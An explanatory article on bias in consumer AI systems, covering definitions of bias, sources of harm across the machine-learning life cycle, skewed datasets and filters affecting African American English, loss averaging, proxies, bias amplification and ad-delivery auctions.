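# Bias in Consumer AI Systems and the Ethical Frameworks Proposed to Address It

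## What bias in a consumer AI product means

Bias in a consumer AI product is a systematic difference in how the product treats, serves or portrays groups of people, when that difference is unfair by some stated standard. These products include voice assistants, search engines, chatbots and the systems that pick online advertisements. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements about criminal records more often than searches for other names did. An employer who looked up a person could therefore see an advertisement suggesting a criminal record even if the person had none.

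A consumer AI product can treat people unfairly even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. These products use machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples and applies them to new cases. Unfair patterns can enter at almost any stage of this process.

### How a company makes a learned product

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) divide the work of building a machine learning system into steps that fit most products. For example, a company that wants a voice assistant to turn speech into text first decides whose speech the assistant should handle, then records or buys the speech of some of those people. Workers transcribe the recordings, and their transcripts serve as labels, the answers that the program should learn to give. The company also discards recordings it considers too noisy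 or too short. People make all of these choices, and each one affects who ends up in the data.

Next the engineers split the data. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, engineers with examples from 1,000 people might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of it, and hold back 300 as the test set. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its errors on the training data are small. The result is a function $f$ that takes features $X$ (the sound of a clip) and returns a prediction $\hat{Y}$ of the true answer $Y$ (the words spoken). The engineers then measure its errors on the test set, and often on a benchmark, a shared dataset that lets companies compare their models.

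*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the step from prediction to action as a decision rule, under which the system acts if the predicted score is above a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise does nothing. An advertising system, for example, might show a job advertisement to everyone whose predicted chance of clicking exceeds some level. Two people with nearly the same score can then get opposite treatment, and the data do not determine where the threshold should be.

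Once the company releases the product, its buyers may not resemble the people in the recordings. Many products also continue to train on users' clicks, corrections and abandoned searches. If a search engine puts one result at the top, more people click on it, and those clicks then count as evidence that it belonged there. Baumann classifies such feedback loops and explains how they can amplify a bias over time.

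Developers build chatbots through the same steps on a larger scale. A chatbot's core is a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train the model further on judgements, made by people or other models, of which answers are better, a step called preference tuning.

### Error, disparity and unfairness

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this field, and some of the disagreement about it comes from people using different ones.

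In statistics, bias is a systematic error. If $\hat{\theta}$ is an estimate of some true quantity $\theta$, its bias is $E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$, the gap that remains after averaging over many tries. A bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram heavy is biased in this sense, while one whose readings vary around the correct weight is only noisy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts from this meaning in a 2022 publication on bias in AI, but adds that it does not cover the full range of risks. Gizmodo reported that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, told machine-learning researchers in a 2017 keynote that their field usually took bias to mean errors of estimation and sampling, and talked less about what its systems did to different populations.

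"Bias" can also mean a measured difference between groups, such as when a speech recogniser gets more words wrong for one group of speakers than for another, or a job advertisement reaches more men than women. "Disparity" is the better word for this because it leaves open whether anything is wrong. Some differences are harmless or even required. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) gives the example of a financial questionnaire that asks everyone about their green card status, including American citizens, and would be better if it asked only non-citizens.

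Finally, "bias" can mean unfair treatment. In an influential definition, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. It counts discrimination as unfair when the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A regular error that leads to no unfair outcome is not bias in this sense, and neither is an unfair refusal that happens only once.

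A system can be statistically biased without being morally biased. A step counter that adds five per cent to everybody's total has a statistical bias but treats nobody unfairly. A system can also describe the world accurately and still do harm, because the world it describes is unjust. Developers may even introduce statistical bias to avoid moral bias. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine developers who train a healthcare system on deliberately skewed data so that its decisions do not prolong an unjust state of affairs.

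Some writers argue that "bias" should be a neutral word. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025), subtitled "Biased models are fair models", argues for separating bias from discrimination. Waters and Honenberger define bias as the breaking of a symmetry that matters in the context, which covers a biased coin as well as a biased employer. The neutral sense suits engineering, since a model with no leanings could not generalise from its examples. But people who call a product biased are seldom objecting that it generalises. For consumer products it is clearer to say "statistical error" or "disparity" where those are meant, and to keep "bias" for a difference that somebody judges unfair for reasons they can state. Discrimination in law is a separate concept. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) treats bias as a possible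 cause of discrimination, not as its equivalent.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's division

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and habits that predate the system. A model trained on text in which most engineers are men will link engineering with men, whatever its designers believe. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from the need to put human matters into a form a computer can process. A phone screen may fit only five search results, so few users see the sixth, even if it scored only slightly lower than the fifth. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind. A voice assistant built for one country might misunderstand people in another whose accents were missing from its training recordings.

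The division predates today's consumer AI but still applies well enough. Its main lesson is that a system can be biased without anyone involved intending it, and that testing before release cannot catch all bias, because some of it arises only after release.

### Kinds of harm

To describe how bias harms people, Suresh and Guttag adopt the distinction between allocative and representational harm that Solon Barocas, Crawford and two colleagues drew in 2017.

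Allocative harm occurs when a group misses out on a resource or an opportunity. For example, online platforms decide who sees which advertisements for jobs and housing, and people cannot respond to an advertisement they never see. This loss is easy to overlook because they cannot see what other people were shown. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes or demeans a group, or makes it invisible. A chatbot that writes every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man repeats a stereotype to a very large audience, even though it takes no job away from anyone.

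A product causes quality-of-service harm when some people can use it like anyone else but it works worse for them. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis tools, which guess things such as a person's gender or whether they are smiling, and found that the tools performed much worse on images of dark-skinned women.

One event can do more than one kind of harm. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with the criminal-record advertisements. The advertisements cause allocative harm if they lead a lender to turn down loan applicants. Even if no lender sees them, they cause representational harm by tying African American names to crime. Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because outcomes such as loans are easier to count than the effects of a stereotype.

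### Seven sources of harm

Friedman and Nissenbaum's three categories are too coarse for an engineer to work out what to repair. Suresh and Guttag's 2021 list is more detailed and follows the steps a company takes to make a product. They call each of the seven sources a "bias" by convention, though they acknowledge that the word is overloaded. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) restates a very similar list and is the source of the smile detector in the table.

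| Source | How it arises | Consumer example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data describe the world correctly, and the world is unequal | Translation software picks up the link between "nurse" and women from ordinary text |
| Representation | The data contain too few examples of some group | A photo labeller trained mostly on Western pictures does worse on bridegrooms from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement | A proxy stands in for what the makers really want to know, and fits some groups badly | A loan app uses a credit score in place of creditworthiness |
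| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same signal means different things | A filter for aggressive posts misreads a local rapper's lyrics as threats |
| Learning | A choice made in training widens the gap between groups | Engineers shrink a model to fit on a phone, and it loses accuracy on rarer kinds of people first |
| Evaluation | The benchmark does not resemble the users | A smile detector fails on Asian faces, and nobody notices because the benchmark has few of them |
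| Deployment | People use the product for something it was not built for | Hypothetical: a building uses a tool for sorting family photos to decide whom to let in |

The categories overlap, and a single product can have several kinds of bias, one of which can hide another. For example, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, so a tool could fail on most images of them and still get a good overall score.

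Different sources of bias call for different repairs. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical cases. A medical researcher finds that a model for detecting heart attacks misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague finds that his model for rating job applicants from their résumés gives women lower scores. He also adds data on more women, but nothing changes. More data helped the heart-attack model because it had too few examples of women. The hiring model had learned from people's ratings of earlier applicants, and if those people undervalued women, adding more of their ratings would only reinforce the bias.

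They also put this in symbols. $X$ and $Y$ are what the makers would like to know, such as an applicant's real experience and real ability. A sampling function $s$ determines which people get into the data. The functions $r$ and $t$ turn $X$ and $Y$ into things that someone can record, $X'$ and $Y'$, such as the words on a résumé and a rating out of ten. The model learns the relation between $X'$ and $Y'$, not the one between $X$ and $Y$. Collecting more data changes $s$ but not $r$ or $t$, so when the fault lies in $t$, every new record has the same fault.

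People have long disagreed about whether the data alone are to blame for bias. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that an algorithm can itself be biased, and separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. The learning row of the table supports that view. Two models trained on identical data can differ in how badly they serve a minority because their makers chose different model sizes or training goals. It would be odd to attribute that difference to the data. Blaming the algorithm also doesn't excuse the people who chose its size and goal.

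### Compared with what?

Every claim of bias involves a comparison, and many disputes are about which comparison to make. For example, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, put women's share of the world's parliamentary seats at 26.7% and found that women made up on average 29.2% of the people pictured in image searches for lower or single chambers of legislatures. The share in the images is about 21 percentage points below parity but slightly above women's actual share of seats, so whether the search results are biased against women depends on the reference point.

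A result can also be skewed relative to reality. Pew Research Center (2018) compared Google image results for common jobs with American labour statistics and found that, for most of the jobs, women appeared somewhat less often in the images than in the actual workforce. Someone who thinks a search engine should only mirror the world could object to these results, but not to the average figure for parliaments.

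For other products, such as voice assistants, the natural reference point is the error rate that other users get rather than shares, because users care about how often the assistant mishears them. Researchers have turned ideas like these into formal measures of fairness, some of which cannot be satisfied at the same time.

Statistics alone do not determine the reference point for judging bias. Danks and London note that in the United States women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Danks and London find the figure for engineers more suspicious because of the history of discrimination against women at work, though they do not rule out that something unfair keeps men out of speech pathology. Deciding whether either disparity is unfair requires more facts and a view of what the shares ought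 to be.

Companies have to choose a reference point for judging bias in their products. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag asked in their 2019 paper whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that. By then, Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. This is an improvement if the reference point is parity, but if it is the actual share of women CEOs, the judgement depends on whether the results now show more than 5% women.

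## How datasets leave groups out or misrepresent them

A company that has chosen a reference point, such as the actual mix of its users, still has to find data that match it. It usually starts with data that other people gathered for other purposes. People collect recordings, pictures or text, label them, and filter out what looks useless or offensive. Any of these steps can leave a group out or misrepresent it.

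### Collection

Dataset collectors gather what people have put online or agreed to record, so people who do neither are missing before anyone has made a decision about them. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 76% of the world's population uses the internet, but the share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas, and 79% among men and 74% among women.

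English is also far more common on the web than among its users. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the next most common language, on 6.0%. Fewer than one person in five speaks English. W3Techs counts sites, so a shop's one-page site counts as much as a newspaper's. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages for anyone to use, acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its archive, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this. Google, Hugging Face and others have built datasets for training language models from that archive, which spreads the imbalance.

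*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) was an early study of geographic skew in image datasets. The team, at Google, examined ImageNet and Open Images, two free collections that engineers often used when they had nothing better. They could identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, around 45% came from the United States. China supplied about 1% of each collection and India about 2%.

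The team then asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures of their own community for labels such as "bridegroom". Models trained on the two collections were much less likely to recognise these pictures than the standard test pictures, and the ImageNet model often labelled Indian bridegrooms as chain mail. The test may understate the problem, because web search relies partly on image classifiers, so the pictures that are hardest for a classifier may never have come up.

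The image collections that developers use now are far larger, but still skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three of them, including one used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used a language model to assign pictures to countries, based on place names in the captions and a geographical database. In a check against 5,000 captions that they had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries assigned were right. Across 20 everyday things such as houses and flags, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English-captioned pictures that could be placed, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share rose with its GDP (the correlation was 0.82).

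Those figures depend heavily on the language of the captions. In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so a good part of the skew comes from collecting in English. Country names in captions are also a poor guide to who is in the pictures. In LAION-400M, an older collection of captioned web images, captions mention China more than any other country, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found a person in only 23% of the images with those captions.

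Speech data often come from volunteers, which introduces its own skew. Mozilla Common Voice, a project that asks the public to donate recordings, began partly because existing voice datasets underrepresented women, people of colour, disabled people and people who do not speak English. This is hard to fix, as the project's own English collection shows. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) holds 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers, but more than three quarters of the speakers gave no age or gender, and most named no accent.

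| Reported accent | Speakers | Clips | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,918 | 572,552 | 52 |
| England | 3,419 | 203,338 | 59 |
| India and South Asia | 3,011 | 152,535 | 51 |
| Southern Africa | 429 | 60,057 | 140 |
| Scotland | 267 | 68,091 | 255 |
| Philippines | 207 | 7,492 | 36 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | 74 | 1,161 | 16 |

The clip count overstates how well some groups are represented. Scotland has many clips, but they all came from 267 people, so a model trained on them gets many sentences but few Scottish voices. The list has no entry for African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. AAE speakers are presumably included under "United States English" or "Other", where nobody can count them or test how well a product recognizes their speech.

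Men recorded 71% of the clips whose speakers gave a gender, and people in their seventies or older recorded about 1% of the clips with a known age. The Pashto edition is even more skewed by age. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) found that people in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of its clips, and people aged sixty and over recorded less than 0.1%.

Common Voice also records people reading aloud. Mozilla gives "wiki" as the source of 93% of the English sentences, and a typical one is about the redevelopment of a site into residential lots. A volunteer who speaks African American English at home would therefore contribute an accent but hardly any of the dialect's grammar. A recogniser trained only on these clips would have little chance to learn how such a person talks.

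Researchers who clean a dataset for their own purposes can narrow it further. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied how much a model's internal summary of a voice reveals about the speaker's gender, age and accent. They started with an earlier English release of 98,579 speakers and removed people who had not provided the necessary details, people who had described themselves as non-binary or transgender, and people whose accents fell outside five broad groups. Of the 11,209 speakers who remained, 80% were men, 51% had American accents and 5% were seniors. These exclusions made sense for the experiment, but anyone who reused the cleaned data to build a voice product would be leaving out the same people.

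### Labelling

Annotators label raw data by recording, for example, what a picture shows or whether a comment is offensive. A group can lose influence over which labels count as correct, even though annotators delete none of the data.

The usual way to label data is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. Basu and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether each picture showed the thing named in its caption. Any two workers agreed 83.6% of the time on average, which is decent for a question like "is there a house here?". Judging offensiveness is different because it requires knowing how a community talks. Suppose one annotator in ten knows a dialect well enough to tell a friendly insult from a hostile one. If three annotators chosen at random vote on each comment, those who know the dialect hold the majority on only about 3% of comments ($3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3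 = 0.028$). On the other 97%, most of the annotators are guessing, and they can outvote the one who knows the dialect, if there is one.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and four colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had more often marked posts as toxic when the posts contained features of African American English (AAE). Models trained on these labels were also more likely to classify such posts as toxic. When the researchers told annotators that a post was probably in AAE, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that many of the original labels came from misreading.

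*Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by Sap and others, linked toxicity labels to annotators' beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Telling annotators that a post is in AAE would not obviously correct this bias, as it might if they were only misreading the dialect.

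Hiring annotators from the community helps with some questions and not with others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, recruited three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics or computational linguistics and compared their answers with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On whether a text contained features of AAE, the three reached 0.75. On whether it would be appropriate for a language model to produce the text, they reached 0.19, and on whether it reinforced a stereotype, −0.02. A company that needs a single label for "stereotype" will therefore be choosing between speakers of the same dialect, and will not find the answer by counting votes.

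A dataset's list of labels can also exclude people. In Hyderabad, people helping Shankar and colleagues struggled to find anyone from their community who matched the labels "infielder", a position in baseball, or "Captain America".

Some datasets use an existing record as the label instead of having people annotate the data. Baumann recounts a well-known case from American health care, where an algorithm meant to find patients with high needs used their past costs as a proxy. The algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, its members have lower costs and so look healthier in the data. Using clicks as a proxy for usefulness leaves a similar gap, because people who have given up on a search engine don't produce any clicks.

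### Filtering

Web text contains a lot of spam, so developers discard much of it before training. A filter scores each document and keeps those above a threshold. A small difference in how it scores two groups of documents can greatly change each group's share of the training data.

Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 2% are in a dialect. A filter keeps 80% of the mainstream documents and 20% of the dialect ones. It lets through 784,000 of the 980,000 mainstream documents and 4,000 of the 20,000 dialect documents, so the dialect's share falls to 4,000 out of 788,000, or about 0.5%. In general, if $p$ is the share before filtering and the filter keeps a fraction $k_d$ of dialect text and $k_m$ of mainstream text, the share afterwards is

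$$p' = \frac{p\,k_d}{p\,k_d + (1-p)\,k_m}.$$

For a small group, this roughly multiplies its share by $k_d/k_m$, which here is one quarter. Developers often run several filters in a row, which compounds the effect. A second filter with the same $k_d$ and $k_m$ would reduce the share to about 0.13%.

Deas and colleagues measured how much African American English (AAE) remains in 12 public text collections used or intended for training language models. They ran a dialect classifier, originally built from Twitter posts, over the collections and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely label. They searched most of the collections in full and sampled the four largest. Some of the results are below.

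| Collection | Documents | Share detected as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sampled) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sampled) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| RedPajama, first version | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

In the general collections, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents are in African American English (AAE). The share in FineWeb-Edu is even lower, but that collection was designed to include only educational text, and Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline. They call AAE underrepresented relative to the American population. That comparison is loose, because these collections draw on English from all over the world and many AAE speakers write in mainstream English. Even so, the shares are very small by any plausible measure.

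The two versions of C4, a collection that Google made from Common Crawl, isolate the effect of a filter that removed every page containing a word from a block list of mostly obscene or offensive terms. The counts in the table imply that the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those detected as AAE. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most common AAE feature before filtering and far less prominent afterward.

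All of these shares come from an unreliable classifier. When the three AAE speakers read a sample of the C4 texts that it had rated at least 50% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. They confirmed 44.7% of the texts in the lowest probability band but only 23.0% of those in the highest. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which a classifier trained on tweets can mistake for AAE vocabulary. At least one was in Hawaiian Creole. The real amount of AAE could therefore be well under half of what the table shows, although the classifier must also have missed an unknown amount.

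The African American English (AAE) that gets into training datasets is often a poor sample of how people talk. Among C4 documents detected as AAE, 12% with the block list and 15% without it shared a run of at least eight tokens, or word pieces, with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because their lyrics collection was incomplete, though a run that short can also match by chance. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating AAE on social media to sell things. The annotators judged 24.5% of the texts with AAE features to reinforce stereotypes, but this figure is uncertain because they disagreed about which ones did.

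Developers have largely replaced block lists, which are crude, with filters that use machine learning. Some use a small classifier trained with Wikipedia articles and books as examples of good text and unsorted web pages as examples of bad text. Others are trained on comments that people labeled as toxic, so any bias in those labels affects which documents are used to train a language model. The newest use a language model to rate each document's quality or educational value. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on equal numbers of documents classified as African American English (AAE) and as mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAE documents.

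This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the filters on documents that their classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, but annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 documents with that rating. If the same holds for the collection used here, many of the "AAE" documents were lists of keywords, which a filter should remove. A second experiment avoided this problem by using interviews with AAE speakers, along with tweets and lyrics, but it had no mainstream texts for comparison. Most of the filters favoured the interviews over the tweets and lyrics. Similarity to Wikipedia does not fully explain the results either, since two of the three filters that favoured AAE had used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

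The interviews point to a limit on better filters, because transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation are so scarce on the web that even a perfect filter would have few to keep. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. They could examine only public collections, because companies such as OpenAI do not release the text used to train their chatbots. Some of the public collections imitate commercial ones, so a similar pattern is likely in consumer products but not established.

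### More data and better samples

*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) points out that collecting more data reduces random error but not systematic error. In the worked example, someone who draws 10,000 filtered documents to estimate the dialect's share will get about 0.5%, give or take 0.07 percentage points. With a million documents, the margin shrinks to 0.007 points, but the estimate is still about a quarter of the true 2%.

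The text collection FineWeb has more than 130 times as many documents as C4, but a smaller share of them register as African American English (AAE). If the share found in the sample holds throughout, FineWeb still contains about 13 million such documents, compared with 280,000 in C4. A model might therefore learn more AAE from FineWeb, depending on how training weighs rare examples against common ones. But more data of the same kind cannot supply what the source lacks, such as everyday conversation or the writing of people who are offline. That material has to be collected from the missing group directly, which is more expensive.

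Collecting more data from a group can also put that group at risk. Deas and colleagues warn that gathering African American English (AAE) without its speakers' consent could expose private information, and that more of the wrong kind of AAE would teach models to caricature it. They cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A chatbot can understand a dialect without imitating it, and the two abilities may require different data.

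Even a perfectly proportional sample of everything Americans have written would preserve historical bias. It would include parodies of Black speech and sneers at it in the same proportion as people had published them, and a model trained on the sample would accurately learn those associations.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, however, hold that a real and well-studied difference between populations is not a bias, even if it is unfair to the people concerned. By that definition, a model that accurately reproduces an unequal society has no error to correct. The disagreement is partly about the word "bias", but it affects what a company does with its data. An archive search for historians should turn up parodies of Black speech, because they are part of the record. But a voice assistant that models its Black customers' speech on those parodies misrepresents those customers, even if every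 document in its training data is genuine.

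## How training and optimisation add to the bias

A model can serve one group worse than another even if its training data are genuine and include every group in its true proportion. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and that average can be low even when the error for a small group is large. Bias can also arise when a product turns the model's predictions into actions.

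### Minimising the average error

In the notation of Suresh and Guttag, training looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}\,[J(f(x),y)].$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the distribution of examples in the training data, $E$ is the average over that distribution, and $J$ is the loss, which measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the true answer is $y$. If each group $g$ supplies a share $p_g$ of the examples and has an average loss of $L_g$, the expression equals $\sum_g p_g L_g$, so each group's loss counts in proportion to its share of the data.

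For example, a voice assistant has to decide how much longer to wait after a user falls silent before it answers. Suppose the ideal extra wait is 0 seconds for 90% of users and 1 second for the other 10%, who often pause in the middle of a sentence. The engineers fit one shared number $c$ by squared error, so the average loss is

$$0.9\,c^2 + 0.1\,(1-c)^2.$$

The derivative of the average loss is $2c - 0.2$, which is zero at $c = 0.1$, so the assistant waits an extra tenth of a second. The loss is then $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for the large group and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for the small one, or 81 times as much, but the average is only 0.09. An extra half second would give both groups a loss of 0.25. Training doesn't lead to that wait because it minimises the average loss, which would also rise to 0.25.

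Ten times as much data with the same mix of users would still give 0.1. A different loss function would change the answer, though not always for the better. With absolute error in place of squared error, the best value of $c$ is 0, and the small group gets no extra time. Engineers can also count the two groups equally, a technique called reweighting, but this gives half a second, which suits neither group well. Suresh and Guttag make the same point about HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. It differs in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may suit none of them even if the data represent all of them equally.

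Small groups have a second disadvantage because they supply fewer examples, though more data can reduce it. Suresh and Guttag note that a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the sample matches the population exactly. In a sample of 10,000 people, that group supplies 500 examples and everyone else supplies 9,500. If a model estimates a quantity separately for the two groups, and individuals vary equally within both, the typical random error is $\sqrt{9500/500} \approx 4.4$ times as large for the small group.

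### Why deleting the race column does not remove race

If the assistant could tell the two groups apart, it could serve both well by waiting 0 seconds for one and 1 second for the other. In other products, the same ability lets a model treat people differently when it should not. Deleting the column that records race or gender may not prevent this, because other columns usually contain much of the same information and can act as proxies for it.

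Many weak proxies for group membership add up to a strong one. For example, two groups of equal size might differ in ten features, such as following a certain musician, each of which is twice as common in the first group as in the second. If the features are independent within each group, the odds that someone with all ten belongs to the first group are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. Real features overlap, so the true odds would be lower, but a large platform can use far more than ten.

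Meta uses surnames and postcodes as proxies for users' race when it checks its advertising for racial disparities, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains. A model can pick up similar proxies without explicitly estimating race, because training strengthens any pattern that reduces the loss. If that pattern correlates with race, the model's predictions will too.

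In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. It also had a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. According to Imana and colleagues, a later outside audit found that demographic bias persisted in that tool despite the settlement's measures.

Deleting the column can even make a product worse. If the voice assistant's engineers removed everything that distinguished the two groups of speakers, they would have to return to a single wait of 0.1 seconds for both. They would also find it harder to check whether the product was failing either group.

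### Amplification

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its data. Suppose two thirds of the people cooking in a set of training photos are women, and the model has to guess the gender of a cook whose face and body are hidden. If it always guesses "woman", it will be right 67% of the time. If it guesses "woman" two thirds of the time at random, it will be right only 56% of the time, since $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$. A model that picks the most likely answer therefore labels every such cook a woman. Other clues in a photo weaken the effect, but when they are poor, the model still labels nearly every cook a woman.

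Whether a system exaggerates a bias in its training data depends on how it chooses its answer. If two-thirds of the examples lean one way, a chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities can preserve that proportion, although its settings or preference tuning may push it towards the most likely answer.

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term "bias amplification" to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues on situation recognition, in which a system identifies what is happening in a picture and who is taking part. A model amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. If two thirds of the cooks in the training data are women, a model that labels two thirds of cooks as women amplifies nothing, even if that share is an unfair picture of who cooks. People who disagree about the right share can still agree that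 amplification is a fault, because even someone who wants a system to mirror the world has reason to object if it turns 67% into 100%.

Later researchers improved the measure and looked for the causes. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that the 2017 measure combined different kinds of amplification and did not account for some groups being more common than others. Guessing that someone is cooking because she is a woman is a different mistake from guessing that someone is a woman because they are cooking, and the two may need different fixes.

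*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to classify. For example, if the object in a woman's hand is blurry but her gender is obvious, the model may use her gender to guess what the object is. The strength of amplification was also related to the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and to the amount of training data, and it could vary greatly during training. A company that tests only one version of a model could therefore get a misleading result.

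Some amplification comes from the optimisation procedure. Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers in the direction that reduces the error. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that when data are scarce, gradient descent can give too much weight to features that are only moderately useful. The model then predicts some answers more often than they occur. Leaving out selected features reduced this bias without harming accuracy. Other bias could not be removed without losing accuracy, as with the hidden cooks, where matching the true proportions lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points.

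*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how design choices such as the number of parameters combine with features of the data such as unequal group sizes to amplify bias. A product that retrains on its users' clicks can also feed the amplified bias back into its own data.

### The advertising auction

Advertising shows how optimisation can exclude people even when the predictions are accurate. An advertiser writes an advertisement, sets a budget and chooses a target audience. The platform then decides which members of that audience actually see it, a step called delivery. Each time someone in the audience opens a page with an advertising slot, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana and colleagues give Meta's formula:

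$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The advertisement with the highest total value wins the auction.

Suppose an employer bids one dollar per click on a job advertisement, and the platform predicts that 2.0% of one group and 1.8% of another will click. Leaving aside the quality score, the advertisement is worth 2.0 cents per viewer in the first group and 1.8 cents per viewer in the second. If a rival advertisement is worth 1.9 cents for everyone, the job advertisement wins every auction for the first group and loses every one for the second. Of every 1,000 people in the second group, 18 would have clicked, but none of them sees the advertisement. In practice, the values of rival advertisements vary, so the split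 is rarely this extreme.

Both predictions in this example could be exactly right, and the employer may never have mentioned either group. A bid of $1.06 would have reached both groups, since $1.06 \times 1.8$ is just over 1.9 cents.

Competition from other advertisers can exclude people as well. If rivals bid more to reach one group, an advertiser with a low bid loses the auctions for that group, even when both groups are equally likely to click. An earlier study by Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that this was why their advertisements for science and technology careers reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click on them.

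### Testing who sees an advertisement

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested Facebook from outside by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. To isolate the platform's contribution, they ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and never targeted by gender or race. Any difference in who saw the advertisements therefore had to come from their content and how the platform processed it.

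They also tested the effect of budget by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach.

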